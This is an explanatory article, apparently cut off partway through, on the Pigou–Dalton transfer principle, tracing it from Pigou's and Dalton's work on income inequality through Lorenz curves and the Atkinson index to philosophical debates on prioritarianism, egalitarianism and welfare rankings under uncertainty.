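# The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: from income inequality to the welfare functions used in AI

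## The principle and its origin in the measurement of income inequality, 1912 to 1970

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle is a rule for comparing distributions of income, or of some other good, within a group of people. Under the principle, a distribution improves when a fixed amount is transferred from someone who has more to someone who has less, provided the giver does not become the poorer of the two. It is named after two British economists, Arthur Cecil Pigou, who gave the argument for such transfers in 1912, and Hugh Dalton, who turned it into a test for measures of inequality in 1920. Philosophers later applied the principle to well-being instead of income, and machine-learning researchers now use it when they choose what a system should maximise on behalf of many people. Its implications depend a good deal on whether the transfer is of income, well-being or some other good.

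### What counts as a transfer

A distribution can be written as a list of levels, x₁ to xₙ, one for each person. If person i has less than person j, a Pigou–Dalton transfer moves an amount d from j to i, where xᵢ + d is no greater than xⱼ − d, and leaves everyone else's level unchanged. If the two have incomes of 10 and 90, d can be any amount up to 40.

The principle has a strict form, under which such a transfer makes things better, and a weak form, under which it does not make things worse. A rule based only on total income meets the weak form but not the strict one, because a transfer does not change the total. The same is true of a rule based only on the smallest income, because such a transfer cannot lower the smallest income, and a transfer between two richer people does not raise it.

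To judge which distribution is "better", economists use a social welfare function, a formula W that turns the whole list of incomes into a single number, with higher numbers for better distributions. The strict form of the principle requires W to rise with every Pigou–Dalton transfer. An index of inequality must instead fall. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, states this requirement in terms of the opposite transfer: moving income from a poorer person to a richer one must always raise the index.

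The ban on reversing the order matters little to anyone who also accepts Anonymity, the condition that swapping which person holds which level makes no difference. Suppose 60 moves from a person with 90 to a person with 10, leaving them with 30 and 70. The definition excludes this transfer because the richer person becomes the poorer. But a permitted transfer of 20 would leave them with 70 and 30, which Anonymity ranks as equal to 30 and 70, so the larger transfer must count as an improvement too. The same holds for any amount less than the full gap of 80, at which point the two people have traded places.

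### Pigou's argument and Dalton's assumptions

Pigou first argued for transfers from rich to poor in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), though most people now read his restatement in *The Economics of Welfare*. The argument there rests on diminishing marginal satisfaction, the idea that each further pound a person receives goes to a less pressing want than the last. Moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" therefore satisfies stronger wants at the expense of weaker ones, which raises total satisfaction. Pigou added the condition that the transfer must not shrink the national dividend, his term for the country's total real income.

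Pigou's argument depends heavily on the words "of similar temperament". He conceded that if the rich were inherently able to get more satisfaction from a given income, the benefit of transfers would be seriously doubtful. He also considered a milder objection, that the difference comes from upbringing and a poor man who suddenly comes into money wastes it. He replied that if the higher income lasts, especially long enough for a new generation to grow up with it, the poor develop the capacity to enjoy it. This prediction is about lasting changes in income, so it does little to justify a single transfer between two people who happen to differ in temperament.

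Pigou also argued, borrowing from John Stuart Mill, that people want to be richer than others more than they want to be rich. Much of the satisfaction the rich get from their income comes from comparison with others, and they keep that satisfaction if they all lose income together. This supports Pigou's conclusion, but it also means that one person's satisfaction depends on other people's incomes, a complication that the theory soon left out.

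Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, made the three assumptions explicit: the economic welfare of different people adds up, income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and each person's welfare rises more and more slowly as income rises. He compared unequal incomes to uneven rainfall over farmland, which matters to the cultivator only for its effect on the crop. On this view, income inequality is objectionable because it reduces total welfare. Dalton therefore defined inequality as the ratio of the total welfare that an equal division of the same income would produce to the total welfare that the actual division produces.

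If welfare is the natural logarithm of income, the incomes of 90 and 10 used earlier give a total welfare of 6.80. A transfer of 20 changes the incomes to 70 and 30 and raises the total to 7.65, compared with 7.82 for an equal split. Dalton's ratio falls from 1.15 to 1.02. With any function that rises ever more slowly as income grows, the poorer person gains more welfare from the transfer than the richer person loses.

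Dalton needed that generality because he did not know the true relation between income and welfare. He thought the logarithm, which he took from Bernoulli, gave too much welfare to large incomes, and he preferred c − 1/x, under which welfare approaches a ceiling. Each function yields its own measure of inequality, and nobody could say which was right, but Dalton could assert the principle of transfers without settling the question. The principle began as a consequence of utilitarianism applied to income. Equality had no value of its own in the argument, and a transfer of welfare itself would have left the utilitarian sum unchanged.

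### Testing the measures

Dalton then tested the statisticians' usual measures of spread. The mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, can fail to detect a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one. For example, incomes of 10, 30, 80 and 120 have a mean of 60 and a mean deviation of 40. If the second person gives 10 to the first, the incomes become 20, 20, 80 and 120, but the mean deviation stays at 40 because one person has moved towards the mean by as much as the other has moved away. Dalton's own example was an old-age pension for people on small incomes. The mean deviation falls if a tax on large incomes pays for the pension, but doesn't change if the tax falls on people just below the mean.

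The standard deviation does fall, from 43.0 to 42.4. Dalton gave the general reason in a footnote. If an amount h goes from an income x₁ to a smaller income x₂, the sum of squared deviations drops by 2h(x₁ − x₂ − h), which is positive for every transfer smaller than the gap between the two incomes. Gini's mean difference, the average gap between all pairs of incomes, also passed the test. Dalton rated a measure that the statistician Arthur Bowley had based on the quartiles "very indifferent", because it changes only when a quartile does. But he thought the income data of 1920 were so poor that economists would often have to use the worse measures, which were easier to calculate from incomplete data.

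A measure can pass the test without tracking welfare. Pigou had argued that, for a fixed total income, a smaller standard deviation probably means more satisfaction. His proof expands the satisfaction function around the mean income. The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and the next term reduces total satisfaction in proportion to the squared deviations. Dalton objected that the remaining terms are negligible only when deviations are small, and that many deviations were very large in every important modern country. Pigou later acknowledged in a note that Dalton had shown the probability to be low. The four incomes above support Dalton's objection. Moving 20 from the richest person to the second richest gives 10, 30, 100 and 100, which has a standard deviation of 40.6, lower than that of 20, 20, 80 and 120. Yet its sum of logarithms is also lower, at 14.91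 against 15.16.

Dalton acknowledged that the principle applies only where total income and the number of people are both fixed, and by no means in all such cases. He proposed further principles for the remaining cases. One of them, which followed from his definition of inequality, was that raising all incomes in the same proportion reduces inequality. None of the seven measures he tried behaved that way. The standard assumption now, as Cowell sets it out, is that doubling every income leaves inequality unchanged. The principle of transfers is still in use, although the definition from which Dalton derived it is not.

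### Lorenz curves and the result of 1970

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini complained in 1921 that Dalton had misread the Italian measures, which were meant to describe inequality of income, not of welfare. The dispute was still unresolved half a century later, when the British economist Anthony Atkinson published the paper that reorganised the subject. According to Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, Atkinson agreed with Gini that the measures should describe income inequality, but he followed Dalton in justifying them by social welfare, since any measure of income inequality implies some idea of it. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.

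The central result uses the Lorenz curve. Line people up from poorest to richest and plot, for each fraction of the population, the share of total income that this fraction receives. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. For two distributions with the same number of people and the same total, the following three statements are equivalent:

- A series of Pigou–Dalton transfers, together with swaps of names, leads from the second distribution to the first.
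- The Lorenz curve of the first is nowhere below that of the second.
- For every concave function u (one whose slope never increases), the sum of u(x) over all people is at least as high for the first as for the second.

Two of the links are easy to see. A transfer from j to i raises the cumulative income of any group of the poorest that includes i but not j, and leaves the other groups' totals unchanged, so no part of the curve falls. And if u is concave, it rises for the receiver by at least as much as it falls for the giver. Getting from the curves back to a finite series of transfers is harder, and relies on a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, which Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) take as their starting point in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*.

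The equivalence also holds for functions that are not sums. Mathematicians call a function of the whole list of incomes Schur-concave if swapping two people's incomes leaves it unchanged and no Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers it. If one Lorenz curve is nowhere below another, all Schur-concave functions rank the two distributions the same way. Mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient is Schur-concave but is not a sum of separate terms for each person. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) credit Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett with dropping the requirement of a sum in 1973.

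If the curves cross, indices that satisfy the principle may rank the two lists differently, as in the case above. In the list 20, 20, 80, 120 the poorest quarter has 8.3% of all income and the poorest three quarters have 50%. In 10, 30, 100, 100 the figures are 4.2% and 58.3%, so the curves cross. Equalising transfers cannot turn either list into the other, so the principle does not rank them, and the ranking depends on the index chosen.

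| Incomes | Mean deviation | Standard deviation | Gini coefficient | Atkinson index (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 80, 120 | 40 | 43.0 | 0.396 | 0.313 |
| 20, 20, 80, 120 | 40 | 42.4 | 0.375 | 0.262 |
| 10, 30, 100, 100 | 40 | 40.6 | 0.354 | 0.306 |

The last column is Atkinson's own index. It starts from the equally distributed equivalent income: the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. The index is the proportion by which this falls short of the mean μ. If rescaling all incomes is to leave inequality unchanged, the formula has to be

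A = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)),

where ε, greater than zero, sets the degree of aversion to inequality. At ε = 1 the bracketed expression gives way to the geometric mean divided by μ. For incomes of 90 and 10 the geometric mean is 30 and the mean is 50, so A is 0.40: an evaluator with this much aversion would give up 40% of total income to have the rest divided equally. After the transfer to 70 and 30, the figure is 8%. The case ε = 1 corresponds to Bernoulli's logarithm and ε = 2 to the function Dalton preferred, under which A for the original pair is 0.64. Atkinson also repaired a defect in Dalton's ratio, which changes if one adds a constant to everybody's welfare. The equivalent income does not.

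The meaning of the function u changed between Dalton and Atkinson. Dalton used it to describe how much welfare a person gets from income. In Atkinson's version, as Aaberge and colleagues explain, it describes how a social planner values different people's incomes, which is not inherently utilitarian. The curve may flatten as income rises because extra money adds less to a person's welfare, or because the planner cares more about people who have little. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which is convenient for measuring income inequality but hides an ethical disagreement.

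In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks also loosened Dalton's restriction to fixed totals by replacing income shares with cumulative amounts, so that one curve reflects both the size of the total and its division. A distribution can then rank higher even though it has become more unequal. In the figures Cowell uses for American households, the average income of the poorest fifth grew by 10.1% between 1974 and 2004, and that of the richest fifth by 58.6%. The Lorenz curve fell along its whole length, so every inequality index that obeys the principle rose, including the Gini, which went from 0.395 to 0.466. But the average income of every fifth also rose, so any sum of increasing concave functions of income still ranks 2004 above 1974.

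### Do people accept it?

The economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv about the principle. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) describes the design. The students read about an imaginary country where people differed only in income and two economic programmes would affect only incomes. One question asked whether incomes of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13) would make the community better off, or whether the two were equally good. The second list comes from the first by a transfer of 1 from the middle person to the next one down. The students later read the principle stated in words and could then change their earlier answers.

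Only 47% agreed with the principle in its numerical form, and 33% in its verbal form. Few changed their minds, and several other research teams have found similar rates of rejection. Almost everyone approved of a transfer from the very richest to the very poorest, so they were not rejecting redistribution itself. The disagreement was over transfers between people in the middle. In the example, the gap between the second and third persons shrinks from 3 to 1, but the poorest person, who gains nothing, now trails the next by 4 instead of 3. Three of the ten gaps between pairs of people widen. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) makes the general objection that reducing the distance between two people does not necessarily reduce inequality in the whole group. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, add that Pigou and Dalton had left several readings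 of the principle open, and that theorists since 1970 had settled on one that may not fit how people perceive inequality.

The students' answers concern income rather than well-being. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that respondents may think the poorest person's life gets worse when the neighbours pull ahead, which is also Mill's point about comparison. If so, the students were rejecting the assumption that welfare depends only on one's own income, and they might well accept the principle for well-being. The survey can't establish whether they rejected that assumption or the principle itself, but it does weaken the claim that the principle is obvious when applied to money.

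### Several goods and different tastes

The other difficulty is a logical one that arises when people hold several goods. With income alone, it is always clear who has more. For several goods, Fleurbaey and Trannoy used a very cautious version of the principle, which covers a transfer only if the giver starts with at least as much of every good as the recipient and more of at least one, and still has no less of any good afterwards. This causes no trouble if everyone has the same tastes. But if even two people's tastes differ, no consistent ranking of all possible allocations can satisfy both this principle and weak Pareto, the condition that an allocation everyone prefers is better.

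An example with two people and two goods shows why. Ann ranks bundles by three times her apples plus her loaves, and Bob ranks them by his apples plus three times his loaves. The scores only record each person's own order of preference, and the example does not depend on comparing Ann's scores with Bob's.

| Allocation | Ann's apples and loaves | Bob's apples and loaves | Ann's score | Bob's score |
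|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 and 1 | 9 and 7 | 22 | 30 |
| Q | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 28 | 20 |
| R | 7 and 9 | 1 and 7 | 30 | 22 |
| S | 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 | 20 | 28 |

In P, Bob has more of both goods. Transferring one apple and three loaves from him to Ann makes them equal and gives Q, which is therefore at least as good as P. Both people prefer R to Q. In R, Ann has more of both goods, and a transfer from her to Bob gives S, which is therefore at least as good as R. But both people prefer P to S, so the ranking is circular.

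The total stock of goods varies in this example. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that when the stock is fixed, the conflict disappears with two people but remains with three or more. They still see a use for transfers of goods where people's preferences are unknown, or where there are ethical reasons to disregard them, as with the black market in kidneys.

Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe (2006), in *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*, trace the problem to the word "better-off". If one person holds the bundle (70, 50) and another holds (120, 30), we can't say whether moving some of the first good between them helps the worse-off person until we decide who is worse off. They use the social ranking itself to decide, by asking whether it would be better for everyone to have the first bundle or for everyone to have the second. The principle then works, but it restricts the ranking.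 If the ranking adds up a separate term for each person, transferable goods must have fixed weights that are the same for everyone. If apples and bread are both transferable, for example, the rate of exchange between them must be the same for each person.

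## The axiom that separates prioritarian and egalitarian rules from utilitarianism

Philosophers who apply the principle to well-being avoid the problem of several goods. Well-being means how well a person's life goes, measured on a scale that allows both levels and differences in well-being to be compared across people. Each person's level already reflects their tastes and the apples and loaves they hold, so it is clear who is better off. But Dalton's argument no longer works, because a transfer of well-being itself leaves the utilitarian sum unchanged.

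The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example in which four people have well-being levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5. A transfer of 3 from the first person to the second changes the levels to 7, 5, 25 and 5. The table gives scores for this transfer and for another in which the third person gives 5 to the first.

| Levels | Sum | Sum of square roots | Generalized Gini score | Levels from lowest to highest |
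|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 25, 5 | 42 | 11.81 | 68 | 2, 5, 10, 25 |
| 7, 5, 25, 5 | 42 | 12.12 | 74 | 5, 5, 7, 25 |
| 15, 2, 20, 5 | 42 | 12.00 | 73 | 2, 5, 15, 20 |

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, so it ranks all three equally and fails the strict form of the principle. The sum of square roots is a prioritarian rule, which adds up g(w) for each person's well-being w, where g is strictly concave, so it rises more and more slowly. This rule ranks both transfers as improvements. The generalized Gini rule does too. It multiplies each level by a weight that depends on rank (here 4 for the lowest level, then 3, 2 and 1) and adds the results. Maximin compares only the lowest levels, so it ranks the first transfer as an improvement but the second as neither better nor worse, and it also fails the strict form. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest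 levels in turn, and it ranks the second transfer as an improvement because the third-lowest level rises from 10 to 15.

### Three axioms and five rules

Two more axioms distinguish the rules that satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle from one another. Separability means that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the well-being levels of people who are equally well off in both. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in people's well-being levels.

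| Rule | Pigou–Dalton (strict) | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sufficientist | No | Yes | No |

A sufficientist rule sets a threshold of well-being and gives people below it absolute priority over people above it. The rule works like a prioritarian rule below the threshold and like the utilitarian rule above it, so it fails Pigou–Dalton only for transfers between two people above the threshold. Its defenders see no reason to care about inequality between the rich and the super-rich.

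Leximin fails Continuity because it ranks levels of 1, 9, 12 and 15 above 1, 7, 50 and 100, but the order reverses if everyone in the first outcome loses even a tiny amount. The failure matters because it comes from the absolute priority that leximin gives to whoever is worse off. Suppose a thousand people have a serious chronic illness and one of them also gets headaches. Under leximin, it is better to stop the headaches from getting slightly worse than to cure the other 999. Continuity rules out this absolute priority, but it is stronger than necessary, because it also excludes a prioritarian rule that uses a second concave function to break exact ties, even though that rule gives nobody absolute priority.

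Only the prioritarian rule in the table satisfies all three axioms: Pigou–Dalton, Separability and Continuity. With at least three people, any complete ranking that satisfies these axioms along with Strong Pareto and Anonymity must be prioritarian. Separability and Continuity require the score to be a sum with one term for each person. Anonymity makes each term the same function g, Strong Pareto makes g increasing, and Pigou–Dalton makes it strictly concave. Without Pigou–Dalton, g could be a straight line, which gives the utilitarian rule, or it could rise faster and faster, which gives priority to the better-off.

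The result applies to a finite population. For an endless series of generations, *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives an explicit ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton and Strong Pareto if every set of possible well-being levels has a lowest member. It also proves that, for some sets of levels that descend without end, any complete ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton and never treats a gain as a loss depends on a mathematical object that nobody can construct explicitly.

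### What Separability adds

Both prioritarian and generalized Gini rules satisfy Pigou–Dalton, so the principle cannot explain their disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three people, one of whom, Rick, lives far from the other two. The example uses Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Outcome | Able | Baker | Rick | Generalized Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
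| A | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| B | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| D | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

Able gains 4 and Baker loses 10 in the move from A to B and in the move from C to D. In A and B, Rick is at 70 and Able is the worst-off, so Able's gain is multiplied by 3 and outweighs Baker's loss, 12 to 10. In C and D, Rick is at 10 and Able is second from the bottom, so his gain is multiplied by 2 and falls short, 8 to 10. The rule therefore ranks B above A but C above D, although neither move affects Rick. A prioritarian rule may favor both moves or reject both, but it must treat them the same way. It rejects both if g is the logarithm and favors both if g(w) = −1/w.

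Pigou–Dalton doesn't apply here, because Baker loses more than Able gains. If Baker lost only the 4 that Able gained, the change would be an improvement under both kinds of rule, whatever Rick's level. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, stresses that neither axiom implies the other and considers Separability the more contestable.

The usual argument for Separability comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who pointed out that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether people should have children now. He was criticising the view that average well-being is what matters, but the point applies to any rule under which the well-being of remote, unaffected people can change a decision. Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends egalitarianism, argues against Separability with a case in which space travellers can divert a mineral-rich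 asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit. Temkin thinks the travellers should make a larger sacrifice if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even though the inhabitants' own well-being and the benefit to them are the same in both cases. Prioritarians can reply that the benefit is worth just as much in both cases, though it is a pity, if the inhabitants are better off than everyone else, that the asteroid can't go to someone needier.

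### Equality or priority

The philosophical debate about these rules largely goes back to a lecture that Parfit gave in 1991 and condensed in Parfit (1997). He started from Thomas Nagel's example of a father who can move to the suburbs, which would suit his healthy child, or to the city, where his other child could get treatment for a serious condition. Parfit set the children's welfare levels at 25 and 9 in the suburbs and 20 and 10 in the city. The suburbs have the higher total, but Nagel would choose the city and call the decision egalitarian.

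Parfit separated two reasons for choosing the city. An egalitarian thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On Parfit's Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and comparisons with other people are irrelevant. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe, but not because others are lower down. The Priority View leaves open how much more the benefits matter, and moderate priority does not justify Nagel's choice. The sum of square roots and the sum of logarithms are both still higher for the suburbs. With g(w) = −1/w, the sum is higher for the city, but only slightly, at −0.150 against −0.151.

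Parfit's levelling-down objection applies only to the egalitarian reason. Suppose the better-off suffer a misfortune that brings them down to everyone else's level. If inequality is bad in itself, this is an improvement in one respect, although it benefits no one. An egalitarian who accepts Strong Pareto will say that things are worse overall, but must still concede that they are better in that respect. Levelling down does not benefit the worse-off, so it is not a Pigou–Dalton transfer, and the objection does not count against the Pigou–Dalton principle. All the rules in the table, including the generalized Gini rule, rank levelling down as a change for the worse.

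Temkin replies that the objection relies on the false assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child who will be happy. Having the first child seems worse, yet it is worse for nobody, because the happy child would never exist. Prioritarians can answer that levelling down looks wrong even without the assumption. It is hard to believe that levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5 are in any respect better than 3, 7, 10 and 15, when the worst-off have so much less.

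The two reasons need not lead to different rankings. By the decomposition theorem, any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity, Pigou–Dalton and Continuity can be written as total well-being minus a measure of inequality. For a prioritarian rule, one such measure is the total minus n times w*, where w* is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, applied to well-being instead of income. With square roots, w* for levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5 is 8.72, so inequality is 42 − 34.88 = 7.12. After the transfer of 3, inequality is 5.29 and the total is unchanged. An egalitarian can approve of the transfer because inequality has fallen, and a prioritarian can approve because the benefit went to someone worse off.

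Philosophers disagree about how much difference then remains. The economist Marc Fleurbaey holds that the two views can rank outcomes identically. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, agrees and argues that their minimum requirements are equivalent. Egalitarianism requires that, other things being equal, an outcome is better if one pair of people is more equal. Prioritarianism requires that a fixed benefit does more good if it goes to the worse-off of two people. Suppose one person is at 7 and another at 2, and 3 units are available. Giving them to the first produces 10 and 2, and giving them to the second produces 7 and 5. Preferring the second option is the same as approving a Pigou–Dalton transfer of 3 units from the person at 10 to the person at 2.

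In *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) argues that prioritarianism and egalitarianism must sometimes diverge. He takes the prioritarian value function to be a sum of separate terms and the egalitarian one not to be, and he describes two alternatives that are equally good on the first view but not on the second. Much of this dispute depends on definitions. If an egalitarian is anyone who counts inequality as bad, an egalitarian can use a prioritarian formula. If egalitarian value must depend on how people compare with one another, the two views differ over Separability, as they did in the case of Able and Baker. Both views satisfy Pigou–Dalton on either definition.

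### Adler's argument from competing claims

The principle still needs an argument that a utilitarian might accept, and Adler builds one from Nagel's idea that people have claims of differing urgency. A person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, and no claim if both are equally good for them. Suppose a transfer would move 3 units of well-being from Iris to Juan, who is worse off and would be no better off than Iris afterwards. Iris has a claim against the transfer, Juan has a claim for it, and nobody else has a claim. A claim might be stronger because more well-being is at stake or because the person is worse off. The amount at stake is the same for both, so if a person's level of well-being matters at all, Juan's claim is stronger and the transfer is an improvement.

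Adler's argument depends on that "if". A utilitarian can say that only the amount at stake matters, so the two claims balance exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this as a rival axiom: when two people's interests conflict and no one else is affected, the better outcome is the one favoured by the person with more to gain or lose. Together with the Pareto conditions and Anonymity, this axiom yields the utilitarian rule. Adler's argument therefore does not refute utilitarianism, but it does show that giving even the slightest weight to a person's level of well-being is enough to reach the Pigou–Dalton principle.

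Adler limits the principle to transfers between people who have behaved equally prudently, and prudently enough, so it does not apply when someone is worse off through their own recklessness. He also admits that other popular ways of thinking about justice do not clearly support the principle. On Temkin's view, for example, the worse-off have complaints about inequality within an outcome. If we measure each person's complaint by how far they are below the best-off person, the complaints in the four-person example add up to 58 both before and after the transfer of 3, because the giver's complaint grows by as much as the receiver's shrinks.

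### Broome's rescaling objection

Broome has also questioned whether prioritarianism is a distinct view. If we define a new measure of well-being, v = g(w), the prioritarian sum of g(w) is the sum of v, so any prioritarian rule is utilitarian on the new measure. In the four-person example, the first person goes from 10 to 7 and the second from 2 to 5. With square roots as the new measure, the first loses 0.52 and the second gains 0.82. Because the gain exceeds the loss, the change is no longer a Pigou–Dalton transfer on that scale. It raises total well-being, and Dalton's original argument would be enough to justify it.

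Prioritarians reply that a measure of well-being has to be plausible in its own right, but v is designed to produce a particular moral ranking. The two measures differ on factual questions, such as whether going from 2 to 5 benefits a person more than going from 7 to 10. If there is an independent way to compare such differences, the two theories are distinct.

McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, doubts that there is a single way to measure differences in well-being. One method relies on judgements about strength of preference, such as that a person prefers $1 to nothing more strongly than $11 to $10. Another infers the size of the differences from how people rank gambles. McCarthy cites evidence that the two methods give different scales, so the same ranking could be utilitarian on one and prioritarian on the other. He argues that people's intuitions in favour of the transfer principle are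 unreliable if they have not noticed which scale they are using. Broome had gone further in 1991, concluding that in an otherwise prioritarian framework the principle is false more or less as a matter of meaning. The prioritarian reply is sound only if the scale is fixed first, because otherwise it is unclear what counts as transferring a fixed amount of well-being.

### Calibration dilemmas

Even people who agree on a scale of well-being may disagree about how much priority to give the worse off. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, show that modest priority in small cases can have extreme consequences in large ones. Suppose Ann and Bob could both be at level w, or Ann could be at w − 0.9 and Bob at w + 1, where one unit might be a year of very happy life. The unequal outcome has a higher total, but only by 0.1, so choosing the equal one seems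 reasonable. If a prioritarian would make that choice at every level, then no gain, however large, to half of a population can outweigh a loss of 8 units to the other half.

The choice implies that the unit just above w adds less to the score than the 0.9 just below w. Because g is concave, that 0.9 adds at most nine-tenths as much as the whole unit below w. Each unit therefore counts for less than nine-tenths of the one beneath it. If the unit just below w counts as 1, all the units above w together count for less than 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. The units below w count for more the lower they are, and the first eight add up to more than 11.9.

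A prioritarian might limit the preference for equality to people who are not already very well off, but this helps less than one would expect. Suppose someone prefers the equal outcome only at levels up to 100, and only when Ann would otherwise lose at least 0.75 for Bob's gain of 1. They must still prefer everyone at 75 to half the population at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million.

The Atkinson form of prioritarianism, in which multiplying everyone's well-being by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, leads to an implausible conclusion from an even weaker assumption. Suppose that, at a single level of well-being, someone prefers equality between two people to a loss of 0.5% for one and a gain of 1% for the other. They must then hold that a 2% loss for half the population outweighs any gain for the rest.

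These results don't apply to the generalized Gini rule, because its weights depend on rank rather than level, but it faces its own dilemma. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and for each pair of neighbours in the ranking there is some case in which equality between the two is better than a loss of 0.9 to one and a gain of 1 to the other. Each person's weight must then be less than nine-tenths of the weight of the person ranked just below, so the weights shrink by a factor of about 10²²⁹ over 5,000 ranks. The rule therefore ranks everyone being at w above half being at w − 2 and half at w + 10²²⁹. The standard Gini weights (1, 3, 5 and so on, starting from the best-off) avoid this only because they imply so little aversion to small inequalities, except among the very best-off.

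The Pigou–Dalton principle alone does not lead to these dilemmas. It covers transfers in which nothing is lost, while the dilemmas begin with a willingness to give up some total well-being for equality. The sum of square roots satisfies the principle, but it favours the equal outcome for Ann and Bob only when w is below about 4.5. Other rules that satisfy it can be as close to utilitarianism as one likes. The dilemmas are a problem for people who accept the principle out of a wish to give the worse-off substantial priority. Nebel and Stefánsson see three ways out: find a different kind of theory, accept the extreme conclusions, or stop objecting to small inequalities. They hope for the first but are pessimistic about it, and regard their results as some indirect support for utilitarianism.

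But utilitarians who follow Dalton have a similar problem with money. Suppose a utilitarian favors equality only because extra money benefits people less the richer they are. If, at every level of wealth up to $100,000, that utilitarian would rather two people both have that amount than one have $1,000 more and the other $500 less, they must also prefer both people having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion.

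## What happens to the principle when outcomes are uncertain

When chance affects how well people's lives go, a person's expected well-being can differ from the well-being they end up with, and equalising one does not necessarily equalise the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where a fair coin determines the well-being of two people, Carlie and Dave. If it lands heads, Carlie gets 80 and Dave gets 20, and if it lands tails, they get the reverse. The alternative is 50 each for certain.

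Suppose a fair coin toss would leave either Carlie or Dave with a well-being of 80 and the other with 20, while the alternative guarantees each of them 50. The Pigou–Dalton principle ranks the certain alternative above either result of the toss, because a transfer of 30 from the better-off person to the worse-off one would produce 50 each. But each person's expected well-being, the average of the possible levels weighted by their probabilities, is 50 under both options. If expected well-being is what matters to Carlie and Dave, neither has a self-interested reason to avoid the toss.

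### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that many philosophers regard as one of the best arguments for utilitarianism. Dalton had simply assumed that different people's welfare adds up, but Harsanyi derived the sum from premises about risk. The theorem ranks prospects, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* list the premises that lead to utilitarianism. Besides a measure of well-being that allows comparisons between people, they are:

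- **Bernoulli:** one prospect is better for a person than another if it gives that person higher expected well-being, and equally good if the expectations are equal.
- **Ex Ante Pareto:** if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better overall.
- **Expected social value:** each outcome has a social value W, and prospects rank by the expected value of W.
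- **Anonymity**, as before.

A fair coin toss between any two outcomes gives each person the same expected level as the outcome halfway between them, so by Ex Ante Pareto the toss and the halfway outcome are equally good. The social value of the halfway outcome must therefore be the average of the other two social values. The same reasoning works for any odds, so W must be a weighted sum of people's levels, plus perhaps a constant. The weights are positive by Ex Ante Pareto and equal by Anonymity. The sum of square roots violates this averaging condition because it is 14.14 when Carlie and Dave have 50 each, but 13.42 for each result of their toss.

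### State Dominance against Ex Ante Pareto

Even if a prioritarian gives up the premise about expected social value, a much weaker premise, State Dominance, still creates a problem. Under State Dominance, one prospect is better than another if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world.

With square roots, levels of 80 and 20 are as good as 45 each. A certain 46 each is therefore better than the result of the toss in both states, so State Dominance ranks it above the toss. But each person's expected level is 4 lower than under the toss, so Ex Ante Pareto ranks the toss higher.

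The conflict also arises without square roots. When a coin decides which of two people gets the higher of two unequal levels, Pigou–Dalton ranks an equal split of the same total above both results. If the ranking is also continuous, an equal split of a slightly smaller total is still better in both states, although it lowers both people's expectations. Generalized Gini rules therefore face the same conflict. So does leximin, which is not continuous but still ranks 46 each above 80 and 20. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) proved in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that every welfare function that gives weight to equality conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto in some cases if it is applied to final outcomes. Utilitarianism avoids the conflict because 46 each has a lower total than 80 and 20 in both states.

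### Three ways to extend a prioritarian rule

In the formulas below, p_s is the probability of state s, w_is is person i's well-being in that state, and g is the prioritarian's concave function.

- **Ex post:** Σ_s p_s Σ_i g(w_is). Score each final distribution, then take the expectation.
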